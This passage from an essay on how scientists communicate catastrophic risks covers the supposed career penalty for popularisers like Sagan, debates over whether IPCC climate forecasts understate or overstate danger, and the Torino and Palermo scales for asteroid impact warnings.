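Sagan's output dipped in the late 1970s, when he was making *Cosmos*, and then recovered. By Shermer's count, he published more than one scientific paper a month from 1983 until his death in 1996, the years when he was most famous. This is good evidence against the claim that he had given up science for television. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* therefore calls the term "Sagan effect" a misnomer. That is right if the term means that fame ruined his research, but colleagues could still have believed it had.

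A count of Sagan's papers doesn't show how much he contributed to them. Morrison, who admired him, writes that Sagan usually left the details to others and that most of his papers were collaborations. The biographer William Poundstone told Shermer that Sagan's weakness was a lack of follow-through, because he would ask an interesting question and then move on to another. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who often defended him, thought Sagan had a reputation for not being "solid" partly because he never built up a body of work on one topic. An Academy member could have had these doubts regardless of Sagan's television work.

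### Do popularisers have worse careers?

Jensen and colleagues looked for a Sagan effect among scientists at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. They compared the public activities that 3,659 researchers listed in their annual reports for 2004–2006 with the researchers' publication records. Those who had done any popularising published 2.38 papers a year, compared with an average of 2.28 for the whole group, and were cited slightly more. The quarter of scientists with the weakest citation records were no more likely than the rest to popularise.

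Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* describes a 13-country study in which academics who wrote popular articles published more research than those who didn't, and worked slightly longer weeks (49.3 hours, compared with 47.8).

These figures refute the idea that only failed researchers talk to the public, but they cannot show that talking to the public is harmless. Suppose an institute has 1,000 researchers. Without interruptions, the best 200 would each publish four papers a year and the other 800 would each publish two. Journalists call 100 researchers from each group, and everyone they call loses a tenth of their output. The 200 who speak will then average 2.7 papers a year, and the 800 who don't will average 2.25. A survey would find that the speakers publish 20% more than the others, although each speaker would have published more without speaking.

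The French data suggest that this kind of selection happens. The table compares scientists who did each kind of popularising with those who did not, using their h-index divided by the length of their careers in years. A scientist with 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times has an h-index of 20.

| Activity | h-index per year, those who did it | h-index per year, those who did not |
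|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Radio or television | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Public lectures | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| School talks | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Open days | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The gap is largest for press and broadcasting, where journalists choose whom to approach. For school talks and open days, where scientists mostly volunteer, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Jensen and colleagues thought other causes probably contributed too. Energetic people may do more of everything, senior scientists have more reason to think about the wider meaning of their work, and explaining research to outsiders might improve the research.

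The team also examined promotion to senior posts, for which 179 of 586 candidates succeeded. Among candidates of the same age with similar publication records, those who popularised had about 50% higher odds of promotion than those who did not. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but the data are consistent with at most a very small penalty for popularising.

CNRS researchers have permanent jobs, however, so the study could not detect the kind of rejection that Sagan suffered at Harvard. A single event in three years was enough to count as popularising, and only 4% of CNRS scientists had done ten or more. The results are reassuring for a researcher who wants to give a talk at a school, but they provide little evidence about how colleagues treat one who goes on television every month to warn of a catastrophe.

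### Randomised tests of online promotion

Randomly assigning which research gets attention avoids the selection problem. Branch, Cȏté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, did this with 550 papers. The team's 11 researchers had an average of about 15,000 followers on Twitter (now X). For each of 11 journals, they repeatedly picked five recent papers at random, none of which they had written, and tweeted about only one.

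In the five journals that supplied download figures, people downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the promoted papers had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* tested a single post about each of 89 papers. After two years, these papers averaged 5.35 citations, compared with 7.09 for 88 papers that got no post, which could also be due to chance.

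Some other trials have found gains. Branch and colleagues describe one in which promoted papers received 12% more citations, but readers also had free access to those papers for a day, and the gain was no longer significant in a reanalysis. In another, tweeted papers gained 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for the rest. An outside reanalysis found no benefit, but the original researchers stand by their result. In *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform*, papers promoted by a paid service had 28% more citations after three years (an average of 48.1, compared with 37.5). Such a service may reach people who already read research and might cite a paper.

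None of these trials tested the Sagan effect directly, because they measured what happened to papers, not what colleagues thought of the people who wrote or promoted them. In a direct test, researchers would give reviewers identical grant applications and tell only some reviewers that the applicant often appears on television.

### What scientists expect from one another

Jensen and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in which 20% of scientists said that researchers who engage with the public are less well regarded by their peers. In *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, 31% of the scientists interviewed blamed universities for poor outreach. Many thought outreach counted for little in tenure decisions, which is a weaker complaint than saying that it counts against a candidate.

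Some scientists say they have been penalized for becoming famous. The neuroscientists Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik and the journalist Devin Powell contacted 190 prominent science communicators for their Scientific American article and got 81 replies. Many said that public work had helped their careers, while others reported mixed or mostly bad effects. One, whom the article calls Roger Smith, had become famous after a major discovery. Anonymous reviewers then called his work "overexposed", and his grant applications started to fail. He turned down a second TED talk and closed his laboratory to the press. Martinez-Conde had a milder experience when her department head complained that her popular writing had overshadowed a "stellar" year of research.

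Grant applications fail for many reasons, so Smith cannot know that his fame was to blame, though the reviewers' remarks are suspicious. The survey also reached only people who had become successful communicators, so it would have missed anyone who left science because of a penalty or kept quiet to avoid one.

Most scientists who keep quiet may do so for reasons other than fear of a penalty. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2007 survey by Poliakoff and Webb in which staff and postgraduates who avoided public engagement had mostly never done it, expected not to enjoy it, felt unskilled or thought their colleagues didn't do it. Lack of time or career rewards mattered much less. But the survey covered public engagement in general, and a scientist who is happy to explain volcanoes to schoolchildren might still be afraid to tell a town to evacuate.

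### How an expected penalty affects warnings

Fear of a penalty can silence people even if the penalty is imaginary. The volcanologist's warning would benefit the whole town, but she alone would suffer if her colleagues thought less of her for it. If she does not yet have tenure, even a small chance of losing her career may seem too great a risk.

Successful communicators often tell young scientists to wait for tenure before addressing the public. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, told Scientific American that assistant professors who write for a general audience probably won't get tenure. Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist who started writing for the public after getting tenure, gave similar advice. *Engagement present and future*, a survey of 480 graduate students and about 370 faculty members, found that the students talked to reporters far less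 often than the faculty did. Reporters also have less reason to call students, so the gap doesn't show how many students stay quiet out of fear. But a junior researcher may be the first to notice a danger, because she is often the one running the instruments. She can ask a senior colleague to speak for her, though this delays the warning and perhaps loses some of the caveats.

The people who do speak are then mostly those who have secure jobs or don't mind a fight. Sagan had both advantages in 1983. He held a named chair at Cornell, whose president admired him, and a former student told Shermer that he seemed to thrive on controversy. The student also recalled that Sagan sometimes insulted his enemies for no good reason and once attacked Republicans during a lecture on space exploration. Shermer and a colleague had six people who knew Sagan rate his personality, and he scored strikingly low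 on agreeableness. A disagreeable person is less likely to be frightened into silence but more likely to annoy the people a warning needs to persuade.

A famous spokesman also lets opponents attack a person instead of a finding. Smithsonian magazine reports that the public came to associate nuclear winter with Sagan alone, although he had done little of the calculation, and that people's feelings about him affected their view of the study. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. mocked his arrogance. Edward Teller later told one of Sagan's biographers that Sagan was "a nobody" who "never did anything worthwhile". Neither criticism has any bearing on how much sunlight the smoke from burning cities would block. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway compare these attacks with those on Rachel Carson, whose critics still write as though she alone had ended the careless use of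 the insecticide DDT.

Colleagues who think less of a scientist for exaggerating give her a reason to be accurate, and Sagan had overstated some of his claims in *Parade*. But if they think less of anyone who appears on television, they penalize careful and careless speakers alike, which does nothing to make warnings more accurate. Silence also harms science. Caplan (2025), in *How stupid has science been?*, argues that American scientists' contempt for public communication is partly to blame for the public's reluctance to defend them against government attacks.

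Some institutions have begun to reward public work. The US National Science Foundation judges grant proposals partly on their wider benefits to society, including how well researchers will share their results with the public, and a biologist at Emory University told Scientific American that his reviewers had welcomed his outreach. Such rewards could help junior scientists speak publicly, and a warning from several people is harder to discredit by attacking one of them. But reporters may still prefer a well-known scientist. Five scientists wrote the TTAPS paper and 20 wrote its companion paper on biological effects, but Congress invited Sagan to debate nuclear winter in 1984, and Pope John Paul II later asked him to discuss it too.

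## Do scientists overstate or understate catastrophic risks?

A scientist who expects colleagues to look down on her for making an alarming claim has a reason to tone it down. Some climate researchers think this happens so often that the public hears an understated account of the danger. Critics of environmental campaigns think scientists instead exaggerate to win attention and funding.

Saying that scientists overstate or understate a risk can mean that their estimates are inaccurate or that they misreport what they believe. Suppose a volcanologist publishes a 5% chance of an eruption this year. If the evidence supports 10%, her figure is inaccurate, though it may be her honest opinion. If she privately believes 10%, she is holding back, even if 5% turns out to be the better estimate. To show that scientists are inaccurate, a critic needs a record of forecasts and outcomes, but showing that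 they hold back or exaggerate requires knowing what they believed when they spoke.

### Hansen's missing glaciologists

James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose 1988 Senate testimony made news, thought scientists were holding back their concerns about sea level rise. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalls a lawsuit between carmakers and California's air regulator in which the carmakers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with his claim that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

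Hansen blamed pressure to be conservative. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer. He also believed that cautious scientists found it easier to get funding, and reported that the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981.

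These are one man's impressions, and Hansen admitted that he could not prove them. But he described a conference held soon after his Senate testimony, where participants told a reporter that, in a secret ballot, most of them would say greenhouse warming had probably arrived. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is evidence that scientists were holding back, although no such ballot took place.

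Hansen's own forecast shows how far a critic of scientific caution can go in the other direction. He supposed that melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 1 cm between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount added would double every decade, for a total of 511 cm by 2095. If the doubling took 20 years, the total would be about 52 cm. He conceded that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time, yet he called a rise of several metres "a near certainty" if emissions kept growing.

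### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for a pattern in climate forecasts by collecting earlier comparisons of projections with measurements. Most of the projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| Quantity | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Less than 2 mm a year (2001 report) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
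| Temperature | The range in the 2001 report | 0.33 °C of warming in 16 years, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Models used in the 2007 report | Less ice in 2007 than in the worst case |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | Scenarios written in 1999 | Near the highest scenario until the financial crisis |
| Temperature and sea level | The first report, in 1990 | Both rose less than projected |

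"Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?" (2013) concluded that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had often predicted too little and rarely too much. The paper calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

The pattern of underestimates is weaker than it looks. One comparison behind it listed five things that were changing faster than expected: emissions, rainfall in wet regions, ice sheet melt, Arctic sea ice and sea level. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would be too low only one time in 32. But the five are not independent, since melting ice sheets raise sea level. If they amount to three separate tests, the chance is one in eight. The panel also forecast temperature well, and temperature drives most of the other changes.

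The researchers' interviewees spoke more about understating risks than overstating them. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the panel's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of the panel's reports, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

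The panel's 2007 sea-level forecast, which left out part of the ice, shows how a committee can arrive at a low number. New observations had shown parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the models predicted. The panel could have used the models anyway with warnings attached, published several rough estimates, or labelled its total a probable lower bound. Instead, it assumed that the ice would keep flowing at a roughly constant rate and gave a range of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

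Several authors told the researchers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. That may be so, but they could have called the estimate a lower bound without knowing anything more.

### Why scientists might hold back

One proposed cause of understatement is fear of attack. In February 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine compounds over the Arctic and announced that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the cloud particles on which the reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic hole did open in 2011, after an unusually cold winter.

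Brysse and her colleagues doubted that fear explained everything, because the pattern began before the worst attacks and the panel's members come from many countries. They thought scientists' own values also led them to understate risks. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so dramatic results seem improper to them and they demand stronger proof. Geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too sensational, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. Statistical convention also guards more carefully against false positives than against missed effects. That is sensible in a laboratory, but the argument about inductive risk counts against it when scientists are warning the public.

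In a sceptical reply on RealClimate, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt called the examples "weak tea". He thought the ice-sheet case showed a preference for numbers over qualitative judgement, and the ozone case showed why scientists should state conditions, since NASA could have said that a hole would open *if* the winter stayed cold. He also named scientists who had been happy to make dramatic predictions, including two who forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. Schmidt said he had criticised that forecast because it had no physical basis, not because he disliked drama.

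Another scientist, commenting as Stefan, replied that such people were exceptions. He wrote that colleagues ridicule those who stick their necks out, and that a text many people must agree on tends towards the lowest common denominator. Schmidt's objection is a strong argument against the claim that all these errors have one cause, but it does less to explain why Shanklin and Harris, who knew the process from the inside, remembered it as they did.

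### Do researchers neglect the worst cases?

Scientists can also understate a danger by not studying it. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that researchers know far too little about whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They cited counts of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports, which showed that warming of 3 °C or more received less attention than its likelihood deserved. They blamed scientists' tendency to err on the side of least drama, the difficulty of the work, and the international targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, which draw research towards those temperatures. They did not say that extinction was likely, but they called for research on it and offered definitions, such as "extreme climate change" for warming of 3 °C or more by 2100.

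Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that extreme scenarios already got too much attention. Two very high-emission scenarios made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the impact volumes of the panel's last two assessments. The reply also listed harms done by exaggerated fears. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy.

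In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that high emissions and catastrophe are different things. Researchers can study high emissions often and still neglect catastrophe, because they can use the highest emissions to estimate wheat yields without asking whether a state might collapse. Moderate emissions could also lead to disaster if the climate proved very sensitive or societies fragile.

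Their arithmetic is less convincing. They list five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. This counts a bad result in any single layer as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required bad results in all five, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and the 99% is an assumption, so the calculation mainly shows how much the risk depends on the way the layers connect.

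### Himalayan glaciers by 2035

The IPCC's 2007 assessment also clearly overstated a risk. Raloff, in *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, quotes its volume on impacts, which gave a very high likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" if they kept shrinking at the present rate. Hundreds of millions of people in Asia depend on the glaciers' meltwater, and the date caused "enormous consternation", according to a summary of Rosenthal (2010), *U.N. Panel's Glacier Warning Is Criticized as Exaggerated*.

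In January 2010 *New Scientist* revealed that the date came from a 1999 interview with a scientist, not from the scientific literature (Vaughan, 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*). Within days the IPCC (2010) admitted that one paragraph of the 938-page volume relied on "poorly substantiated estimates". It stood by its general conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster over the century.

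A reviewer could have caught the mistaken 2035 date for the glaciers by looking up the reference. One faulty paragraph is poor evidence of a habit of exaggeration, but it does show that a committee's procedures catch errors only in the claims its members examine. Specialists had argued at length over the sea-level range, while the glacier date seems to have gone unchecked.

### A worst case becomes "business as usual"

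The misuse of the climate scenario RCP8.5 was a bigger overstatement, and it lasted for years. Researchers produced the scenario in 2011 as one of four possible futures for climate models. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), it assumed that carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and that coal use would grow fivefold. Its makers intended it as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy, but many users presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if nobody did anything more. The three scientists partly blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

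In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters told their colleagues to stop treating the worst-case climate scenario as the most likely outcome. Hausfather explained in Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* that scientists and policy experts had made this simplification first, and the media had then amplified it.

The mistake was easier to make in 2011 than it looks now. Emissions had grown by 30% in a decade, and Brysse and her colleagues later cited that growth as a sign that scientists had been too cautious. Then coal use levelled off and clean energy became cheap. Even in 2022, Kemp and colleagues noted that RCP8.5 was the closest match to total emissions so far, but accepted that this might not last.

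In May 2025 a White House executive order listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as an example of misleading science. In April 2026 *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling and said that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. President Trump then announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. As McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck*, that committee, the IPCC, does not make the scenarios and made no such admission.

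Hausfather and colleagues estimate that a middle scenario, in line with current policies, leads to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.1 to 3.7 °C and about a 2% chance of 4 °C or more. They used provisional scenarios. According to *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), by July the highest of the final scenarios had less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. Compared with RCP8.5, the world seems to have avoided 1.7 °C of warming, but it has avoided about 0.7 °C compared with the average of the old scenarios without climate policy. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore exaggerated both the danger and the progress made against it.

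Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and attach no probabilities to their scenarios. This is modest, but it leaves readers to supply their own probabilities, which is how people came to treat RCP8.5, a worst case, as a forecast. The argument restarted in September, when Roger Pielke, the political scientist who described the honest broker, attacked an opinion article by Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells for calling the new scenarios "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) regards the article as a way of smuggling RCP8.5 back into the debate.

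### How both complaints can be right

Suppose ten volcanologists form a committee. Five put the chance of an eruption at 5%, three at 10% and two at 40%, so the average is 13.5%. The only warning all ten can sign is that the chance is "at least 5%", and the town will probably remember 5%. A television reporter looking for a story interviews one of the two who said 40%. The town hears too low a figure from the committee and too high a figure on television, although everyone has been truthful.

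The committee's estimate will be too low if it publishes only the lower limit its members agree on, as it may do when they think the burden of proof lies on whoever claims a danger. Requiring agreement doesn't by itself lower the estimate, because all ten members would also sign a statement that the chance is "no more than 40%".

Press offices face a different pressure because they need to attract reporters' attention. *Climate Endgame* asks whether climate change could cause collapse "or even eventual human extinction", and calls the question dangerously underexplored. The headline on the University of Cambridge's press release, *Climate change* (2022), refers to the "potential to end humanity". It leaves out collapse, the more likely disaster, and makes an open question sound settled. One example cannot show how common such exaggeration is. News outlets can also understate a danger, as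 those that repeated Trump's version of the RCP8.5 story did.

Knowing who issued a warning does not always show whether it overstates or understates the risk. A committee published the 2035 date, and scientists themselves helped to present RCP8.5 as business as usual. But readers have some idea which way to correct a number if they know it is the least a large group could agree on, or the most striking one a campaigner could find.

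### The reverse bind

Schneider worried that scientists would emphasise frightening cases to win support. Schmidt described the opposite temptation on RealClimate and called it a "reverse double ethical bind". Some researchers believe that fear makes people give up and that only hope gets them to act. A scientist who accepts this may play down the worst cases to win support for policies that would prevent them.

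Schmidt doubted that many scientists hide bad news to motivate people. They would have to think that doing so works well enough to justify the risk of discovery, and they would have to express a hope they did not feel. He found little evidence for any of this. The experiments described earlier make the temptation more understandable, since messages about solutions often did better than gloomy ones. A scientist could also understate the risk without being cynical. She could sincerely feel hopeful, talk about the 2.8 °C, and never get round to mentioning the 2% chance of 4 °C or more.

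Hausfather's case against RCP8.5 was also partly motivational. He told Inside Climate News that the old scenario made the task look harder than it was and could lead to defeatism. His much better reason was that the scenario had become very unlikely. If it had been likely, the risk of defeatism would not have justified dropping it, because people planning a dam or a sea wall need the worst case even if it discourages them.

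### What a fair test would need

Testing whether scientists overstate or understate risks requires forecasts recorded beforehand and outcomes that everyone can observe. One miss proves little, so the test needs many forecasts. Suppose a panel publishes 40 independent forecasts, each with a range that should contain the result 90% of the time. About two results should land above their ranges and two below. If eight land above, the panel has almost certainly been understating the risk, since chance would produce that many less than once in a thousand times. The tester must choose the forecasts before seeing how they turned out and, for climate forecasts, must separate errors about the climate from errors about how much coal people would burn.

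To learn where a distortion enters, a researcher would have to trace one finding from the scientist's private estimate through the paper, the committee's summary and the press release to the news. Brysse and her colleagues mainly examined the committee, while people who complain of alarmism mostly look at the news.

Forecasts of many catastrophes can't be checked this way. Nobody can compare 40 forecasts of nuclear winter or human extinction with what happened, and if a catastrophe given a 1% chance doesn't occur, that reveals little about whether the forecast was accurate.

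It is easier to test whether scientists hold back than whether they are right about a risk, because the test does not require the disaster to happen. Someone could hold the secret ballot that participants at Hansen's conference imagined and compare the results with what the same people say in public. Surveys of AI researchers about extinction come close to this, although an anonymous survey cannot match each answer to its author's public statements. A ballot would show whether scientists say what they believe, but not whether their beliefs about the danger are correct.

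## The Torino scale for asteroid warnings

Astronomers can usually find out within weeks whether an asteroid they have warned about will hit, because they can keep measuring its path. They also have the Torino scale, a public scale that sets in advance which words go with which odds. Sagan had no such scale in 1983. Astronomers adopted it the year after a false alarm that lasted about a day.

### One day in March 1998

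On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth on 26 October 2028. The asteroid is one or two kilometres wide, roughly the size that could threaten civilisation. Marsden's best estimate was that it would pass at 46,000 km, and he thought it "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. His note for reporters said a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Ehrlich's biologists had used a similar phrase, "cannot be excluded", about human extinction.

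According to Chapman's *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999), Marsden had not checked the result with any outside scientist. He gave no probability, so other astronomers calculated one from his distances and got at least one in a thousand. The story made headlines around the world.

Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) asked Marsden for his latest observations. They waited about two hours for the data, then took 15 minutes to find that the chance of a collision in 2028 was effectively zero. The asteroid's possible positions formed a strip more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, which passed close to Earth without touching it. The other astronomers had imagined these positions as a circle with Earth inside it.

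Two colleagues urged Marsden that evening to publish the JPL result, but he refused and was still telling reporters the next day that the asteroid might hit. Later that day Eleanor Helin, also of JPL, found images of the asteroid from 1990. Using these images, JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) put the miss distance at about 960,000 km. The *New York Post* printed the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

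In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) defended the announcement as "science working at its best" because it led people to look for the old images. He cited a later calculation that, on the evidence available in March, the asteroid had a 72% chance of coming closer than the Moon, and conceded that "virtually certain" was a little strong. He had also calculated that a very particular path in 2028 could have brought the asteroid back to hit Earth in 2037 or 2040, with a chance of up to one in 100,000.

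Chapman accepts that figure but replies that it cannot justify a scare about 2028. Chapman's argument is stronger because the observations Marsden already had were enough to rule out the collision, and he could have found this out by phoning a colleague. Marsden was right that astronomers had neglected the asteroid for three months. Chapman says this happened because nobody had organised or paid the JPL specialists to check new discoveries.

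### Binzel's scale

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been working on a rating system since the early 1990s. One of the first people he told was Carl Sagan, at a dinner in Boston in 1992, as Rayl (2005) reports in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*. On an early five-point version, Binzel gave 1997 XF11 a 3.5, higher than he had ever expected to see, because he used the mistaken odds of one in a thousand.

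In June 1999 a workshop in Turin endorsed a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 10, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it as the Torino scale. Astronomers rate an asteroid by its probability of hitting Earth and the energy the impact would release, which depends mainly on the asteroid's size and speed. Each level has a colour and a standard description, which NASA publishes. The table gives shortened versions of the current descriptions.

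| Level | Colour | Chance and damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively no chance, or too small to do harm | None |
| 1 | Green | Extremely unlikely; a routine discovery | No public attention or concern |
| 2 | Yellow | Very unlikely; a somewhat close pass | Attention from astronomers only |
| 3 | Yellow | At least 1%; local destruction | Attention from public and officials if less than a decade away |
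| 4 | Yellow | At least 1%; regional devastation | Same as level 3 |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain; regional devastation | Governments may need plans if less than a decade away |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain; global catastrophe | Governments may need plans if less than three decades away |
| 7 | Orange | Very close pass by a large object this century; global catastrophe | International planning |
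| 8 | Red | Certain; local destruction | None stated |
| 9 | Red | Certain; regional devastation | None stated |
| 10 | Red | Certain; global climatic catastrophe | None stated |

A Torino scale rating does not depend on how soon the impact might come, so Binzel's paper *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* recommended that astronomers always report the rating with the date of the possible impact.

Schneider wanted scientists to keep the odds separate from the question of what to do, but the Torino scale combines them in one number. Deciding that a 1% chance within ten years deserves the public's attention is a judgement about values. Binzel was open about this, telling Rayl that the thresholds were only suggestions and that "everyone's going to have their own threshold". The scale improves on Marsden's improvised note because astronomers settled its thresholds and wording before reporters were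 waiting, and anyone can look them up and object.

### Making the wording less frightening

The original text for level 1 described "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers meant that they should not lose track of the object, but Binzel found that many other people thought worried scientists were watching to see whether everyone would die. Yeomans said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the warnings had also hurt the credibility of NASA's asteroid programme, because the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day.

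Astronomers therefore rewrote the texts and announced the new versions in April 2005. Level 1 became "a routine discovery", and levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". The new texts for levels 1 to 4 also explain that further observations will probably move the object to level 0. The numbers, colours and calculations stayed the same. *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* reports that some critics still thought asteroid risks were too complex to reduce to numbers and colours.

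Rewriting a warning to calm people can be as misleading as rewriting it to alarm them. The rewording of level 1 was honest, because the old text made people more worried than the astronomers were. Two or three asteroids a year now reach level 1, and nearly all soon drop back to level 0.

The new text for level 3 would be misleading if an impact became likely. An asteroid that would destroy only a city stays at level 3 whether its chance of impact is 1% or 90%, because the scale has no level for it between 3 and 8. At 90%, the public would still read that new observations will most likely rule out an impact. Astronomers would presumably add a correction, but they would again have to improvise it.

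### Two real tests

Before 2024, only two asteroids had ever gone above level 1, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on the search for old images of that asteroid. One spent three months at level 2 in 2006. The other was Apophis, which is more than 300 metres wide and was discovered in 2004. That December its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%, which put it at level 4. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) recall that the alert lasted only a few days because astronomers found images, taken three months before the discovery, that ruled out the impact.

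A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting on 22 December 2032. Three centres, at JPL, at the European Space Agency (ESA) and in Italy, calculate such odds separately. Their results agreed to within 20%, but the difference was enough for two of them to rate the asteroid 1 and JPL to rate it 0.

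The odds then rose for more than seven weeks. They passed 1% on 27 January, which moved the asteroid to level 3, and peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by JPL's calculation (2.8% and 2.3% by the others). Two days later they were below 1%. On 24 February the *Final Notification* (2025) from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies formed on the United Nations' recommendation, put them at 0.004%.

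### Why the odds rise before they fall

Suppose an asteroid's possible positions on the day of a possible impact form a line 1.3 million km long that runs across Earth, which is about 13,000 km wide. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations shorten the line. When it is 400,000 km long and still crosses Earth, the chance is a little over 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. When the line shrinks to 100,000 km, the chance is 13% if it still crosses Earth and zero if it doesn't.

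The impact odds of an asteroid that will narrowly miss therefore tend to climb until the line no longer crosses Earth. Most new asteroids miss by a wide margin, so their lines stop crossing Earth early and their odds just fall. That is why Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* could describe the rise in 2024 YR4's odds as unlike what happens with 99.9% of new asteroids.

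A rise like this gives no reason to expect another, even though it looks like a trend. Of 100 asteroids that each have a 2% chance of hitting, about two will hit. If one in five of those that ever reach 20% hit, at most about ten of the 100 can reach it. On 4 February, while the odds were still climbing, IAWN (2025) gave a worst case above 20% in its slides but forecast that the probability would probably drop below 0.1%. This was the right thing to tell the public, since it prepared people for both a rise and an all-clear.

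### The specialists' scale

Astronomers who compare asteroids with one another use the Palermo scale, which Chesley, Chodas and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*. It compares the chance of a particular impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object of at least the same energy will hit Earth before the same date. The formula is

PS = log₁₀ (PI / (fB × DT)), where fB = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) per year.

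PI is the probability of the impact, DT is the number of years until it, E is its energy in megatons, and fB is the expected number of impacts per year of at least that energy. A value of 0 means that this impact is as likely as a random one, −2 means that it is a hundredth as likely, and +2 means that it is a hundred times as likely.

At its peak, 2024 YR4's impact probability (PI) was 0.031, and the possible impact was about 7.9 years away (DT). In January 2025 NASA estimated that the asteroid was about 56 metres wide. At an assumed density of 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre and the predicted speed of 17 km a second, an asteroid that size would release about 8 megatons of energy. The background frequency of impacts at least that energetic (fB) is about 0.0057 a year, or one every 176 years, so the background chance over 7.9 years is 0.045. Dividing 0.031 by 0.045 gives 0.69, whose logarithm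 is −0.16.

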